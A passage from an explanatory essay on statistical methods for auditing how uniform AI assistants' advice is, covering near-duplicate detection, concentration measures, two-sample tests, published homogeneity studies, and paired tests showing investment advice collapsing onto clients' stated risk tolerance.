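With 20 bands of 5 rows, a pair with an overlap of 0.8 has about a one-in-three chance of matching on any given band. A match on one band is enough for the program to catch a pair, so it catches 99.96% of pairs with this overlap. It catches 18.6% of pairs with an overlap of 0.4 and less than 1% of pairs with an overlap of 0.2. Comparing the candidates directly then removes those whose overlap is below the auditor's threshold.

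*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which cleaned web text for training language models, used a different setting, with 14 bands of 8 rows. By the same formula, that would catch about 92% of pairs with an overlap of 0.8 and 1% of those at 0.4. Missing a few copies does little harm in a training set. In an audit, the first setting is the better choice, because a missed pair cannot be recovered later, while an unnecessary candidate adds only one more comparison. Both *SomaliWeb v1* and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* counted pairs as near-duplicates at an overlap of 0.8, but that threshold was chosen for web pages. A suitable threshold for advice depends on how similar honest answers normally are.

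An auditor should keep every answer in a group of near-duplicates, instead of deleting all but one as people do when cleaning datasets. The audit examines how large each group is and how the users in it differ.

SimHash is an alternative that works on single words. It assigns each word a random string of plus and minus ones, adds up the strings for all the words in a text position by position, and makes a fingerprint by recording only whether each total is positive. Texts with similar words get similar fingerprints. In Henzinger's test, 50% of SimHash's matches were correct, against 38% for the shingle method. But SimHash ignores word order, which makes it a poor choice for comparing recommendations. For example, "buy stocks, not bonds" and "buy bonds, not stocks" have identical fingerprints.

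Jaccard overlap can also miss a stock paragraph repeated inside longer answers. If two 400-word answers share only a 40-word paragraph, they have 38 of 758 shingles in common, an overlap of 0.05, and the program will almost certainly not flag them. An auditor can find such paragraphs by counting shared fragments without dividing by the length of the texts. *FindMyText* (2026) includes a method of this kind among several for finding a text inside a longer one.

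### Templates and stock phrases

A template can survive even when most of the words change. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to find such templates by labeling every word with its part of speech and looking for sequences of labels that recur across a collection. For example, "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", so a search for copied shingles would find nothing, but both follow the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

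Shaib and colleagues took the 100 most common sequences in each collection as its templates. When AI models summarised film reviews, on average 95% of the summaries contained at least one six-word template, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. Making one model's answers more random made almost no difference. The gap was much smaller for summaries of medical evidence, at 88% for the models on average and 83% for people, because people write these summaries to a formula. Investment advice may also be formulaic, and an auditor would need examples from human advisers to find out.

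The share of texts that contain a template is also an imprecise measure, because longer texts have more chances to contain one and the share soon approaches 100%. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) compared two collections of AI-written children's stories. "Once upon a time" had a frequency of 59% in the older collection, while no four-word phrase listed for the newer one exceeded 8%. Yet the template rate was 100% for the older collection and still 89% for the newer one. Shaib and colleagues therefore also count templates per word, which adjusts for length.

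Templated writing does not seem to have declined in newer models. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that models from 2025 used a narrower range of grammatical constructions than models from 2023. It attributes this to the newer models avoiding specifics such as names, dates and measures. Leaving these out would matter more in financial advice than in most writing.

Matthews and Hamilton's study of AI-written poems shows why an auditor should also count particular phrases. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, had models write the requests so that no single wording would shape the results, and collected 1,130,888 poems from 16 models. They measured the Jaccard overlap between poems of the same form and subject by the same model, using content words instead of shingles. The average for each model was between 0.096 and 0.148. These averages are higher than those for randomly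 paired poems, but they would look harmless to someone used to a threshold of 0.8.

Simple counts of words and phrases showed much more striking patterns. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

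Average overlap obscures these habits because a stock phrase is a small part of a text. If two poems have 40 different content words each and share only "twilight" and "hush", their overlap is 2/78, or less than 0.03. The average also doesn't show which word a model overuses, such as "plea" or "quiet". The equivalent check for advice is a list of the most common openings and sentences, with the share of answers that contain each. If a sixth of all investment plans contained the sentence "leave the money alone for at least ten years", the list would show it, however varied the rest of the text.

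### Comparing meaning

Two answers can also give the same advice without sharing words or grammar. Kayser-Bril ran into this problem when he compared the lists of historical events. "First successful atomic bomb used in warfare" and "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima" refer to the same event, but a program that matches text would treat them as unrelated.

Embeddings are a partial solution. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For lists u and v, it is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two arrows:

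cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

Clio groups conversations by embeddings. Tamkin and colleagues report that it uncovered networks of accounts misusing Claude, for example to produce search-engine spam, and that several had varied their requests enough to evade simple text matching. But a high similarity score between embeddings doesn't show what two texts have in common. Two answers about investing savings may score high because they make the same recommendation or merely because they share a subject.

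Three short answers show how the methods differ:

- **A:** Put four-fifths of your savings in stock funds and leave the money there for ten years.
- **B:** Never put four-fifths of your savings in stock funds and leave the money there for ten years.
- **C:** Invest 80% through equity trackers, then don't touch it before 2036.

Suppose the 25-year-old receives A. If the retiree receives B, she is warned against a plan that doesn't suit her. If she receives C, she gets the 25-year-old's plan with different wording. The auditor therefore wants a method that flags the pair A and C but not the pair A and B.

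Answer A has 14 three-word shingles. B has the same 14 and one more, "never put four-fifths", so the overlap between A and B is 14/15, or 0.93. A and C have no words in common and score 0. The shingle method gets both pairs wrong. A search for grammatical templates also gets them wrong, because A and B have almost the same sequence of parts of speech and C has a different one.

SimHash flags neither pair at the threshold Henzinger used, which allows about one in 30 bits of the fingerprint to differ. Adding one word to a text as short as A changes about one bit in ten. So SimHash correctly leaves A and B unflagged, but only because they are short. In a 500-word plan, adding a single "never" would barely change the fingerprint.

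An embedding model should give A and C a high score, since they mean the same thing. It will probably also give A and B a high score, because they share a subject and nearly all their words. It would find the pair that matters but might not distinguish it from the harmless one.

| Method | A and B (opposite advice) | A and C (same advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word shingles | Flagged (0.93) | Not flagged (0) |
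| SimHash | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Part-of-speech patterns | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Embeddings | Probably flagged | Probably flagged |
| Extracted recommendation | Not flagged | Flagged |

The last row is the approach Kayser-Bril took with his events. He matched them by date, ignoring the wording, and found that two ChatGPT lists shared an average of 18 events out of 100, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list shared 14. For investment plans, an auditor could have a model read each answer and record the share in stocks and the number of years. The model would record both A and C as "80%, ten years" and B as a warning against that plan.

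This works only if the auditor knows in advance which details matter. The model may also misread an answer. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio's model can invent details or miss what a speaker only implies, so someone should check a sample of the extracted plans against the original answers, including some that the program did not flag.

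## Measuring how concentrated answers are, and against what baseline

Once an auditor has reduced each answer to a recommendation, such as "80%, ten years", they can calculate each recommendation's share of the answers and, from those shares, how concentrated the advice is. The result means little without a baseline, and researchers disagree about what the baseline should be.

### Entropy, effective number and collision probability

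Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next answer. If plan i makes up a share pᵢ of the answers, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero if every answer recommends the same plan. With K different plans, it is highest, at ln K, when all of them are equally common. The logarithm makes entropy hard to interpret, since a value as small as 2.3 corresponds to ten equally common plans.

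The effective number, exp(H), is the number of equally common plans that would give the observed entropy, H. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) used it to measure the variety of factual claims in AI answers. They chose it because, unlike entropy, it is twice as high for a source that is in effect twice as diverse.

Collision probability is the chance that two answers picked at random recommend the same plan:

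C = Σ pᵢ²

Both answers recommend plan i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ. Summing this over all the plans gives the chance that they recommend the same plan, also called Simpson concentration. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to single words, as the chance that two words drawn from a set of responses are the same.

If ten plans each make up 10% of the answers, the effective number is 10 and the collision probability is 0.1. If one plan makes up 73% and the other nine make up 3% each, the effective number falls to 3.2 and the collision probability rises to 0.54. The nine rare plans together add less than 0.01 to the collision probability, because squaring a share of 0.03 gives only 0.0009. They affect the effective number much more, so an auditor who cares about rare advice should prefer that measure.

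Neither figure shows the shape of the distribution. The effective number is 2 when two plans each get half the answers, but also when one plan gets 86.5% and nine others get 1.5% each. An auditor should also report the most common plan's share of the answers.

Collision probability also gives the number of matches to expect. A collection of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is

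n(n − 1)/2 × C

Suppose an assistant has 100 suitable plans and recommends each equally often, so that C is 0.01. Among 1,000 answers there are 499,500 pairs, and about 4,995 will match even though nothing is wrong. Each answer will match about ten others, and the chance that a particular answer has no match is less than one in 20,000. With 10,000 answers, about 500,000 pairs will match.

An auditor who presented thousands of identical pairs as evidence would make much the same mistake as the survey researchers whose test scored each respondent by the closest match. The useful figure is the share of all pairs that match, which estimates the collision probability and is right on average for a random sample of any size.

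Entropy and the effective number are more sensitive to sample size. A sample of 50 answers cannot contain more than 50 plans, so a small sample makes a varied source look less varied than it is. Wright and colleagues point out that taking the same number of answers from every source doesn't solve this, because a repetitive source runs out of new material sooner than a varied one.

Wright and colleagues equalize the samples' coverage before comparing their effective numbers. A sample's coverage is the share of all the source's output that would fall into categories already in the sample. They estimate it as roughly 1 − f/n, where f is the number of categories that appear exactly once and n is the number of answers. If 20 plans appear only once among 200 answers, coverage is about 90%. To equalize coverage, they randomly discard material from the better-covered samples.

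### Changes in how often a phrase appears

An auditor who doesn't know how concentrated answers should be can still look for changes. The simplest screen is to measure the share of answers containing each phrase every week and flag phrases whose share has jumped. This can catch habits like OpenAI's goblin metaphors.

Suppose the phrase "leave the money alone" appears in 2% of 5,000 answers in March and 3% of 5,000 answers in April. The standard error of the difference between two shares is about

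√(p(1 − p) × 2/n)

where p is the combined share, here 2.5%, and n is the number of answers in each month. This comes to 0.31 percentage points, so a rise of one point is 3.2 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur about once in 700 comparisons. But an auditor who tracks 10,000 phrases should expect about 14 such differences by chance alone, and needs a stricter threshold.

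Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problem by measuring how much answers vary when nothing has changed. The census asks language models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree". Parikh compared the answers that 41 models gave to 31 requests in July 2026 with their answers in September and October. The average distance between the two sets was 0.031 bits, on a scale where 0 means identical shares and 1 means no answers in common. Parikh then split the same runs into two random halves, and the distance between the halves was 0.028. The most common insect changed from "ant" to "butterfly", but overall the answers changed hardly more than would be expected by chance.

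Parikh kept the requests fixed, but in an assistant's logs the questions change too, so a phrase about tax allowances will become more common every spring even if the model stays the same. Counting phrases within one topic removes some of this effect, though users may still word their questions differently from month to month.

The same count can compare groups of users, but in that case similar results, rather than different ones, are a reason to look closer. For example, "leave the money alone" might be equally common in answers to retirees and to 25-year-olds.

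### Two-sample tests

Phrase counts can miss a change that is spread thinly over many phrases. A two-sample test compares two whole sets of answers to check whether they could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this approach for checking commercial AI services. Many companies sell access to the same freely available models, and some may run a cheaper, altered version without telling customers. A customer can send the same prompts to the company and to a trusted copy of the model, then run the test on the two sets of answers.

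The test compares how often answers match within each set with how often they match across the two sets. If both sets come from the same source, these rates should be about equal. When only exact matches count, the difference has a simple form. For shares pᵢ in one set and qᵢ in the other, it is

D = Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ² − 2 Σ pᵢqᵢ = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The first two terms are the collision probabilities of the two sets, and Σ pᵢqᵢ is the chance that an answer from one set matches an answer from the other. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this version to compare AI agents' tool choices. If one service recommends stocks 80% of the time and bonds 20%, while another recommends each half the time, D is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

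To find out whether 0.18 is unusually large, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and calculate D again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large D tends to be when the sets differ only by chance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D of 0.18 or more, the test flags a difference.

Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues also counted partial matches, comparing two texts position by position. In simulations with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, this version had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of altered model, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They tested 31 commercial services in summer 2024 and flagged 11. Sample answers from one flagged service, run by Perplexity, suggested it was more repetitive than the original model.

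Newer tests are cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a service to choose from short lists of items such as letters, numbers or colours. They send each of five prompts 50 times, count the answers, and use a chi-squared test to compare the counts with stored counts from the genuine model. They then combine the five results. They tested 16 recent models, and for the four whose costs they analysed, the method was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of those models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

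But Miao and colleagues' test could also flag a service that runs the correct model with different settings. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists system prompt edits, further training and compression among the changes a deployed model can undergo. Many such changes are routine. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 services over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes. One provider replied that it makes changes regularly. A flag from any of these tests shows that two sets of answers differ, but someone still has to find out why and whether it did any harm.

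Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with a running total of evidence, designed so that an auditor can check it at any time.

In the investment case, an auditor could run a two-sample test on the plans given to retirees and to 25-year-olds. If the test flagged a difference, that would show that the assistant treats the groups differently in some way. The absence of a flag would be harder to interpret, because with ten answers per group the test would usually miss even the difference between 80% and 50% in the example above. To claim that the groups got the same advice, the auditor should estimate the size of the difference and show that the data rule out a large one.

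### The Artificial Hivemind and its reanalysis

The best-known claim about uniform AI answers depends heavily on its baseline. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues reported similarity scores above 0.8, which look extreme beside the scores below 0.2 for their randomly paired answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the two answers in each random pair respond to different requests. One answer might be a blurb for an invented religion and the other an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. They measured a median similarity of about 0.11 for such pairs. Any two writers, human or machine, would score higher than that if they answered the same request and stuck to the subject.

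They therefore built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They took answers to 50 requests from a set that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models, and sorted them into ideas by grouping their embeddings. They also had an AI model label the idea in each answer from its text alone for 15 of the requests, because embeddings might be unreliable for checking a measure that is itself based on embeddings.

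Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 with the embedding groups and 0.70 with the AI labels. With the embedding groups, 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, and with the AI labels, 20% did, so a score of 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

Some of the effect remains when measured against this baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even under a setting meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the rate for pairs with different ideas when ideas are grouped by embedding, and 3.1 times the rate when they are grouped by AI labels. The original figure was at least as high under ordinary settings, so these ratios may be slightly too low. The baseline may also be too strict because it consists entirely of AI answers. If models share a style when they write about the same subject, that style raises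 the similarity of different ideas too.

The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as a reference for the similarity scale and "not a matched baseline". The paper thus concedes the main point about the baseline, but the repetition still needs explaining.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the metaphors about time, which Jiang and colleagues had described as forming two main groups, rivers and weavers. In the answers from the 43 models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river. The two-group description was wrong, but a single metaphor dominated both sets. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

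Some answers offered several metaphors without committing to one, and including them raises the effective number of metaphors. It was 6.2 across all 750 answers, but 1.9 among the 617 that committed to one metaphor. An auditor of investment advice would likewise have to decide whether to include answers that list five plans without recommending any.

Neither team compares the AI answers with human ones. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it as often as AI does. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from online workers but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish an Artificial Hivemind, but they do not claim that AI answers are diverse.

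The similarity score also only partly matches human judgments of meaning. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), Qiu, Hu and colleagues had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated at only 0.42 with the embedding similarity of whole answers. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation to 0.61. An auditor who wants to know whether two users got the same advice should therefore not rely on one score for the whole answer.

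### Comparisons with people

Parikh's census counts exact matches between one-word answers, so it doesn't need embeddings. Parikh sent each of 96 requests to each of 105 models up to eight times. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked only to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 28 of the 96 requests, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses.

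How common the words are does not explain this. Parikh calculated that if a program chose among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text, the models' favourite answer would take 12% on average, but it actually took 63%.

For a human baseline, Parikh used each student's first response from older research that asked American students to list as many members of a category as they could. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. For trees, the students' most common answer was "oak", at 31%. Two students picked at random would both say "oak" about 10% of the time, compared with 90% for two of the models' answers.

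Parikh also gave each model one vote, because eight answers from the same model are not independent. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

The comparison is informative but inexact, because the students were making lists while the models had to give one word, and the student data date from around 2004. Students can also be more uniform than the models. When asked for a country, 66% of students named the United States, which the models named only twice in 820 answers. Living in the same place gives people a reason to agree, much as belonging to the same church did in Pew's survey, and the models lack that reason.

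Parikh also scores each model by how rarely all the other models give its answers. This is a good way to find an unusual model, but it would not reveal a fault that every model shared, such as giving retirees the same ruinous plan.

Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, studied a task much closer to giving advice than naming a tree is. They took 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on 448 school essays and asked six AI models to comment on essays from the same assignments. They measured how similar the comments on each assignment were. Different pupils had written the essays, so similar comments mean that different people received similar advice.

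The models' comments were 27% to 50% more similar to one another than the teachers' were. Some of the models' variety came from quoting the essays and suggesting new wording. When Tan and colleagues masked these passages, the gap grew to between 48% and 59%. The models' advice was also narrower in content. Requests for mechanical fixes, such as correcting spelling, appeared in 73% of the models' comments and 48% of the teachers'.

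These results also show why a fixed similarity threshold is a poor guide. The average similarity was 0.25 for the teachers and 0.37 for GPT-5.2, the most uniform of the larger models on this measure. Tan and colleagues used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, and both averages are far below 0.8. An auditor looking for scores above 0.8 would have found nothing unusual, even though GPT-5.2's average was about 50% higher than the teachers'.

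The study compares 61 people with one model at a time, which is the right way to test what happens when one model replaces many teachers. But it doesn't show whether the model adapts its comments less than a single teacher would, because much of the human variety may come from differences between teachers.

Length can also distort comparisons with human answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI-written answers to an open survey question had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for human answers. But the AI answers were typically 31 words long and covered four themes, while the human answers were 12 words long and covered one. Two long answers that each cover most of the obvious points will overlap more than two short ones that each make a single point.

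### Comparisons with web search and earlier models

Wright and colleagues used web search as a baseline that many users would recognise. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall. A program split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims and grouped claims that implied each other. For each topic, they then compared the effective number of claims in the responses with that in the top 40 Google results.

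Search was more diverse than every model in the study, with an average effective number of 3,110 compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. That makes search 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, and the true gap is probably larger because the search results had lower coverage. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, reverses the comparison, describing GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google. The correct figure from these averages is 15.7%.

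Forty web pages have many authors, so it isn't surprising that they contain more distinct claims than one model's output. The comparison is useful for someone worried that people will encounter fewer facts if they stop using search. It is less useful for judging advice, because a search for "how to invest savings" will also give a retiree and a 25-year-old many of the same pages, and nobody would call that a failure of oversight.

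Researchers have also used earlier models as the baseline. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They asked each model for unusual uses of ten everyday objects and sent it the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. They measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between answers from different companies' models released around the same time. For the everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For the open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

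To keep companies with many models from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time choosing one model per company in each period. The distance fell every time. But they collected only one answer per model for each request, so they cannot tell whether individual models became more repetitive. A comparison with older models also doesn't show whether the older ones were varied enough.

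Whether models appear to be converging depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models released from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of wording, grammar, layout and meaning. The distance between models in whole-answer embeddings fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues, but the distance in sentence-by-sentence meaning rose by 9.6%. The gap between models changed significantly on 21 measures and widened on 14 of them. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures where their repetitiveness changed significantly.

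Wright and colleagues, by contrast, found that newer models in most families produced a wider range of claims. Both results can be true because Qiu and colleagues sent the same request many times, while Wright and colleagues varied the wording and counted claims. A model could give the same answer every time to each wording and still make a wider range of claims across 200 wordings. The second design is more relevant to an audit of advice because real users seldom phrase a question identically.

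The studies answer different questions because they use different baselines:

| Study | Baseline | What the baseline leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Answers to unrelated requests | How similar on-topic answers normally are |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Different ideas answering the same request | How often people would share an idea |
| Parikh | Other models, random halves of the same data, and students' first answers | Whether one-word choices predict longer advice |
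| Tan and colleagues | Comments by 61 teachers | How varied one teacher's comments are |
| Wright and colleagues | The top 40 Google results | Whether the facts suit the person asking |
| Patel and colleagues | Earlier models | Whether earlier models were varied enough |
| Qiu and colleagues | Random pairs, answers from the same model, and earlier models | How varied human answers would be |

### A baseline for investment advice

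None of these baselines accounts for what each user needs. For investment plans, an auditor could ask human advisers to write plans for the same clients, as Tan and colleagues did with teachers and essays. It would be cheaper to calculate the expected match rate from the mix of clients.

Suppose 70% of users should get a plan weighted towards stocks, 20% a balanced plan and 10% advice to pay off debts first. If everyone gets the right plan, the collision probability is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Among 1,000 answers, about 270,000 of the 499,500 pairs will match even though every user got the right plan. If the auditor finds a match rate of 0.9, the assistant is giving one of the plans to more users than it suits.

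A match rate of 0.54 would not show that the assistant is working properly, however. Suppose it ignores what users say about themselves and hands out the three plans at random in the same proportions. The entropy, the effective number and the collision probability will all be what the auditor expects. But a user's chance of getting the right plan is also 0.54, so 46% of users will get the wrong one. To detect this, the auditor has to link each plan to the person who received it.

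## Testing whether advice changes with the person

An auditor can test whether the retiree's hospital debt affects her plan by requesting the plan with and without the debt in her description. If nothing else in the request changes, any consistent difference between the plans comes from the debt. This paired test measures input sensitivity, which is how much advice changes when a fact about the user changes.

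The auditor should run the same test on a fact that should not matter, such as the person's surname. Unlike a change in debt, a change in surname should not alter the plan. The auditor should also send an unchanged request several times, because assistants answer with some randomness.

Four invented assistants show why all of this is necessary. The figures are the average change in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points:

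| Assistant | Same request repeated | Surname changed | Debt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailors its advice | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Gives everyone one plan | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reacts to everything | 2 | 25 | 30 |
| Picks plans at random | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If an auditor only removed the debt, the advice would change substantially for three of the four assistants, including the one that picks at random. Changing only the surname would not distinguish the assistant that tailors its advice from the one that gives everyone the same plan. An assistant that put 30 points more into stocks because of the debt would produce the same figures as the one that tailors its advice, so the auditor should write down beforehand which way the plan ought to move.

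As with the two-sample tests, too few answers can hide a real difference. If repeated answers to one request have a standard deviation of 10 points, 20 answers to each version give a 95% margin of error of about 6 points on the difference, and 100 answers to each bring it below 3. Rounding can also hide small effects. When Ross and Lo tested investment advice from four models, 89% to 100% of the percentages were multiples of five, though nobody had asked for round numbers.

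In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) tested whether shopping advice changes with the buyer. They asked OpenAI and Anthropic models for recommendations such as the best customer-management software, and opened each request with one of ten descriptions of the buyer, such as a solo founder or a purchasing executive. The brands recommended to different buyers had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.22 to 0.35, while two batches of answers to the same buyer had an overlap of 0.42 to 0.51. The buyer's description therefore accounts for a drop of 0.12 to 0.20, and the rest of the variation would have occurred anyway.

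Most of the change was among mid-sized brands, while the market leaders stayed on nearly everyone's list. Jack and colleagues had no standard for which changes were warranted, so they can't say whether the different lists given to the founder and the executive were right for them.

### Which facts should change the advice

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) separates a user's firm requirements from their preferences and from assumptions the model adds. If a parent needs six seats and would like low running costs, recommending a five-seat car is an error, but the choice between two suitable minivans is a matter of judgement. A paired test is therefore easiest to interpret when it changes a firm requirement. If the number of seats needed rises from five to six and the assistant recommends the same five-seat car, the advice is wrong for the larger family.

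Even firm requirements can be hard to check in bulk. Hallak and colleagues examined 3,129 car recommendations for people who had specified a drivetrain or transmission. They could confirm that 356 met the requirement and 34 broke it. For most recommendations, they lacked the evidence to tell, often because the answer didn't identify the exact version of the car.

An auditor's checklist of a user's needs can also be too strict or too loose. In *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose two conditions. Each item must be necessary, meaning every acceptable answer meets it, and the items together must be sufficient, meaning no unacceptable answer meets them all. For the retiree, "keeps enough cash to pay the hospital" is plausibly necessary, but "puts no more than 30% in stocks" is not, because a plan with 35% might suit her just as well.

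The method has a model look for counterexamples to a checklist, such as a good answer that fails one of its items, and then revises the checklist. On one set of personalised tasks, the method wrongly rejected 13% of valid answers and wrongly accepted 29% of invalid ones, so an auditor using it would still pass a lot of bad advice. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity to a reference answer, accepted every invalid answer at the same cut-off, even though half of them negated the correct answer.

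Ross and Lo argue that although reasonable advisers disagree about exact percentages, the right plan should not follow almost entirely from one fact about the client. This argument doesn't require them to define the right plan.

### Heuristic collapse in investment advice

A single pair tests one fact in one setting, but a client's debt might matter only if their savings are small. Ross and Lo varied many facts at once by inventing 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debts, investment timeline, stated tolerance for risk and other characteristics. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the clients evenly over the range of each characteristic and keeps the characteristics almost uncorrelated. Among real clients, older people tend to have more savings, so it is hard to tell whether advice depends on age or wealth.

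Four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. For each type of asset, Ross and Lo fitted a simple statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict the recommended percentage from the client's profile. The surrogate shows how much each characteristic contributes to the prediction. They scaled these weights, sⱼ, to add up to 1 and measured their concentration:

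FC = Σ sⱼ²

Concentration uses the formula for collision probability, applied to facts about the client instead of to answers, so it reaches 1 when one fact has all the weight. For GPT-4o's advice on stocks, stated risk tolerance had 88.2% of the weight. Squaring 0.882 gives 0.778, nearly all of the total concentration of 0.780.

Ross and Lo report that risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most of the models. For stocks, the share was 88% for GPT-4o, 69% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4 Mini, so two of the four fall just below that range. The models recommended stocks to aggressive clients and bonds to conservative ones, largely regardless of income. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, in which a decision that should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two. Reading the answers one at a time would not reveal it, because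 a model can discuss a client's age and debts and still recommend what risk tolerance alone would have predicted.

They also measured how similar the portfolios were, using a version of Jaccard overlap that takes account of the percentages. For portfolios p and q, it adds up the smaller of the two percentages for each product and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

J(p, q) = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) / Σ max(pᵢ, qᵢ)

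Comparing a portfolio of 80% in one stock fund and 20% in one bond fund with an even split between the same two funds gives (50 + 20) / (80 + 50) = 0.54.

GPT-4o tailored its advice best by this measure. Its portfolios for two clients overlapped by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5.4. Yet GPT-4o relied far more on a single fact. Average overlap can be low even when an assistant ignores everything else about the client. Suppose an assistant looks only at risk tolerance, which has four levels in this study, and gives each level a portfolio that shares no products with the others. About a quarter of all pairs of clients will share a level and have identical portfolios, and the other pairs will have no overlap. The average is 0.25, lower than for any of the four models, but a retiree and a 25-year-old who both call themselves aggressive investors get the same portfolio.

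Feature concentration fails in the opposite case, when an assistant gives every client the same plan, because the surrogate has no variation to predict and its weights are meaningless. Ross and Lo therefore also report how much of the variation in advice the surrogate predicts (88% for GPT-4o's stocks) and warn against interpreting concentration when that figure is low. An auditor needs overlap to detect advice that ignores the facts about a client, and concentration to detect advice that depends on only one of them.

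The measures diverged again when Ross and Lo required the models to search the web before answering. The overlap between GPT-5.4's portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, possibly because the searches led it to the same current products. But the weight of risk tolerance in its advice on stocks fell slightly, from 55% to 51%.

High concentration isn't always a fault. For GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts, 84% of the weight fell on whether the client was saving for education, which is reasonable because the menu included a college savings plan. Heavy reliance on risk tolerance is more contentious. Ross and Lo acknowledge that earlier researchers found the same reliance and considered it broadly appropriate, but they argue that suitable advice must reflect a client's capacity to bear losses as well as their willingness to risk them. The retiree might be willing to take risks, but she can't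 afford to because of the hospital bill.

The set-up also limits what the study can show about someone like her. None of the 20 products was debt repayment, and the percentages had to add up to 100, so no model could have allocated her money to the hospital first. The sampling would also have produced some improbable clients, such as 25-year-olds with millions in savings. Ross and Lo recommend repeating the test with profiles drawn from real financial data.

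Real users ask for advice in their own words. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had a representative sample of adults write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated the lifetime outcomes of people who followed the replies. An auditor could start with requests like these and add or remove one fact at a time.

### Reassurance as the default in personal advice

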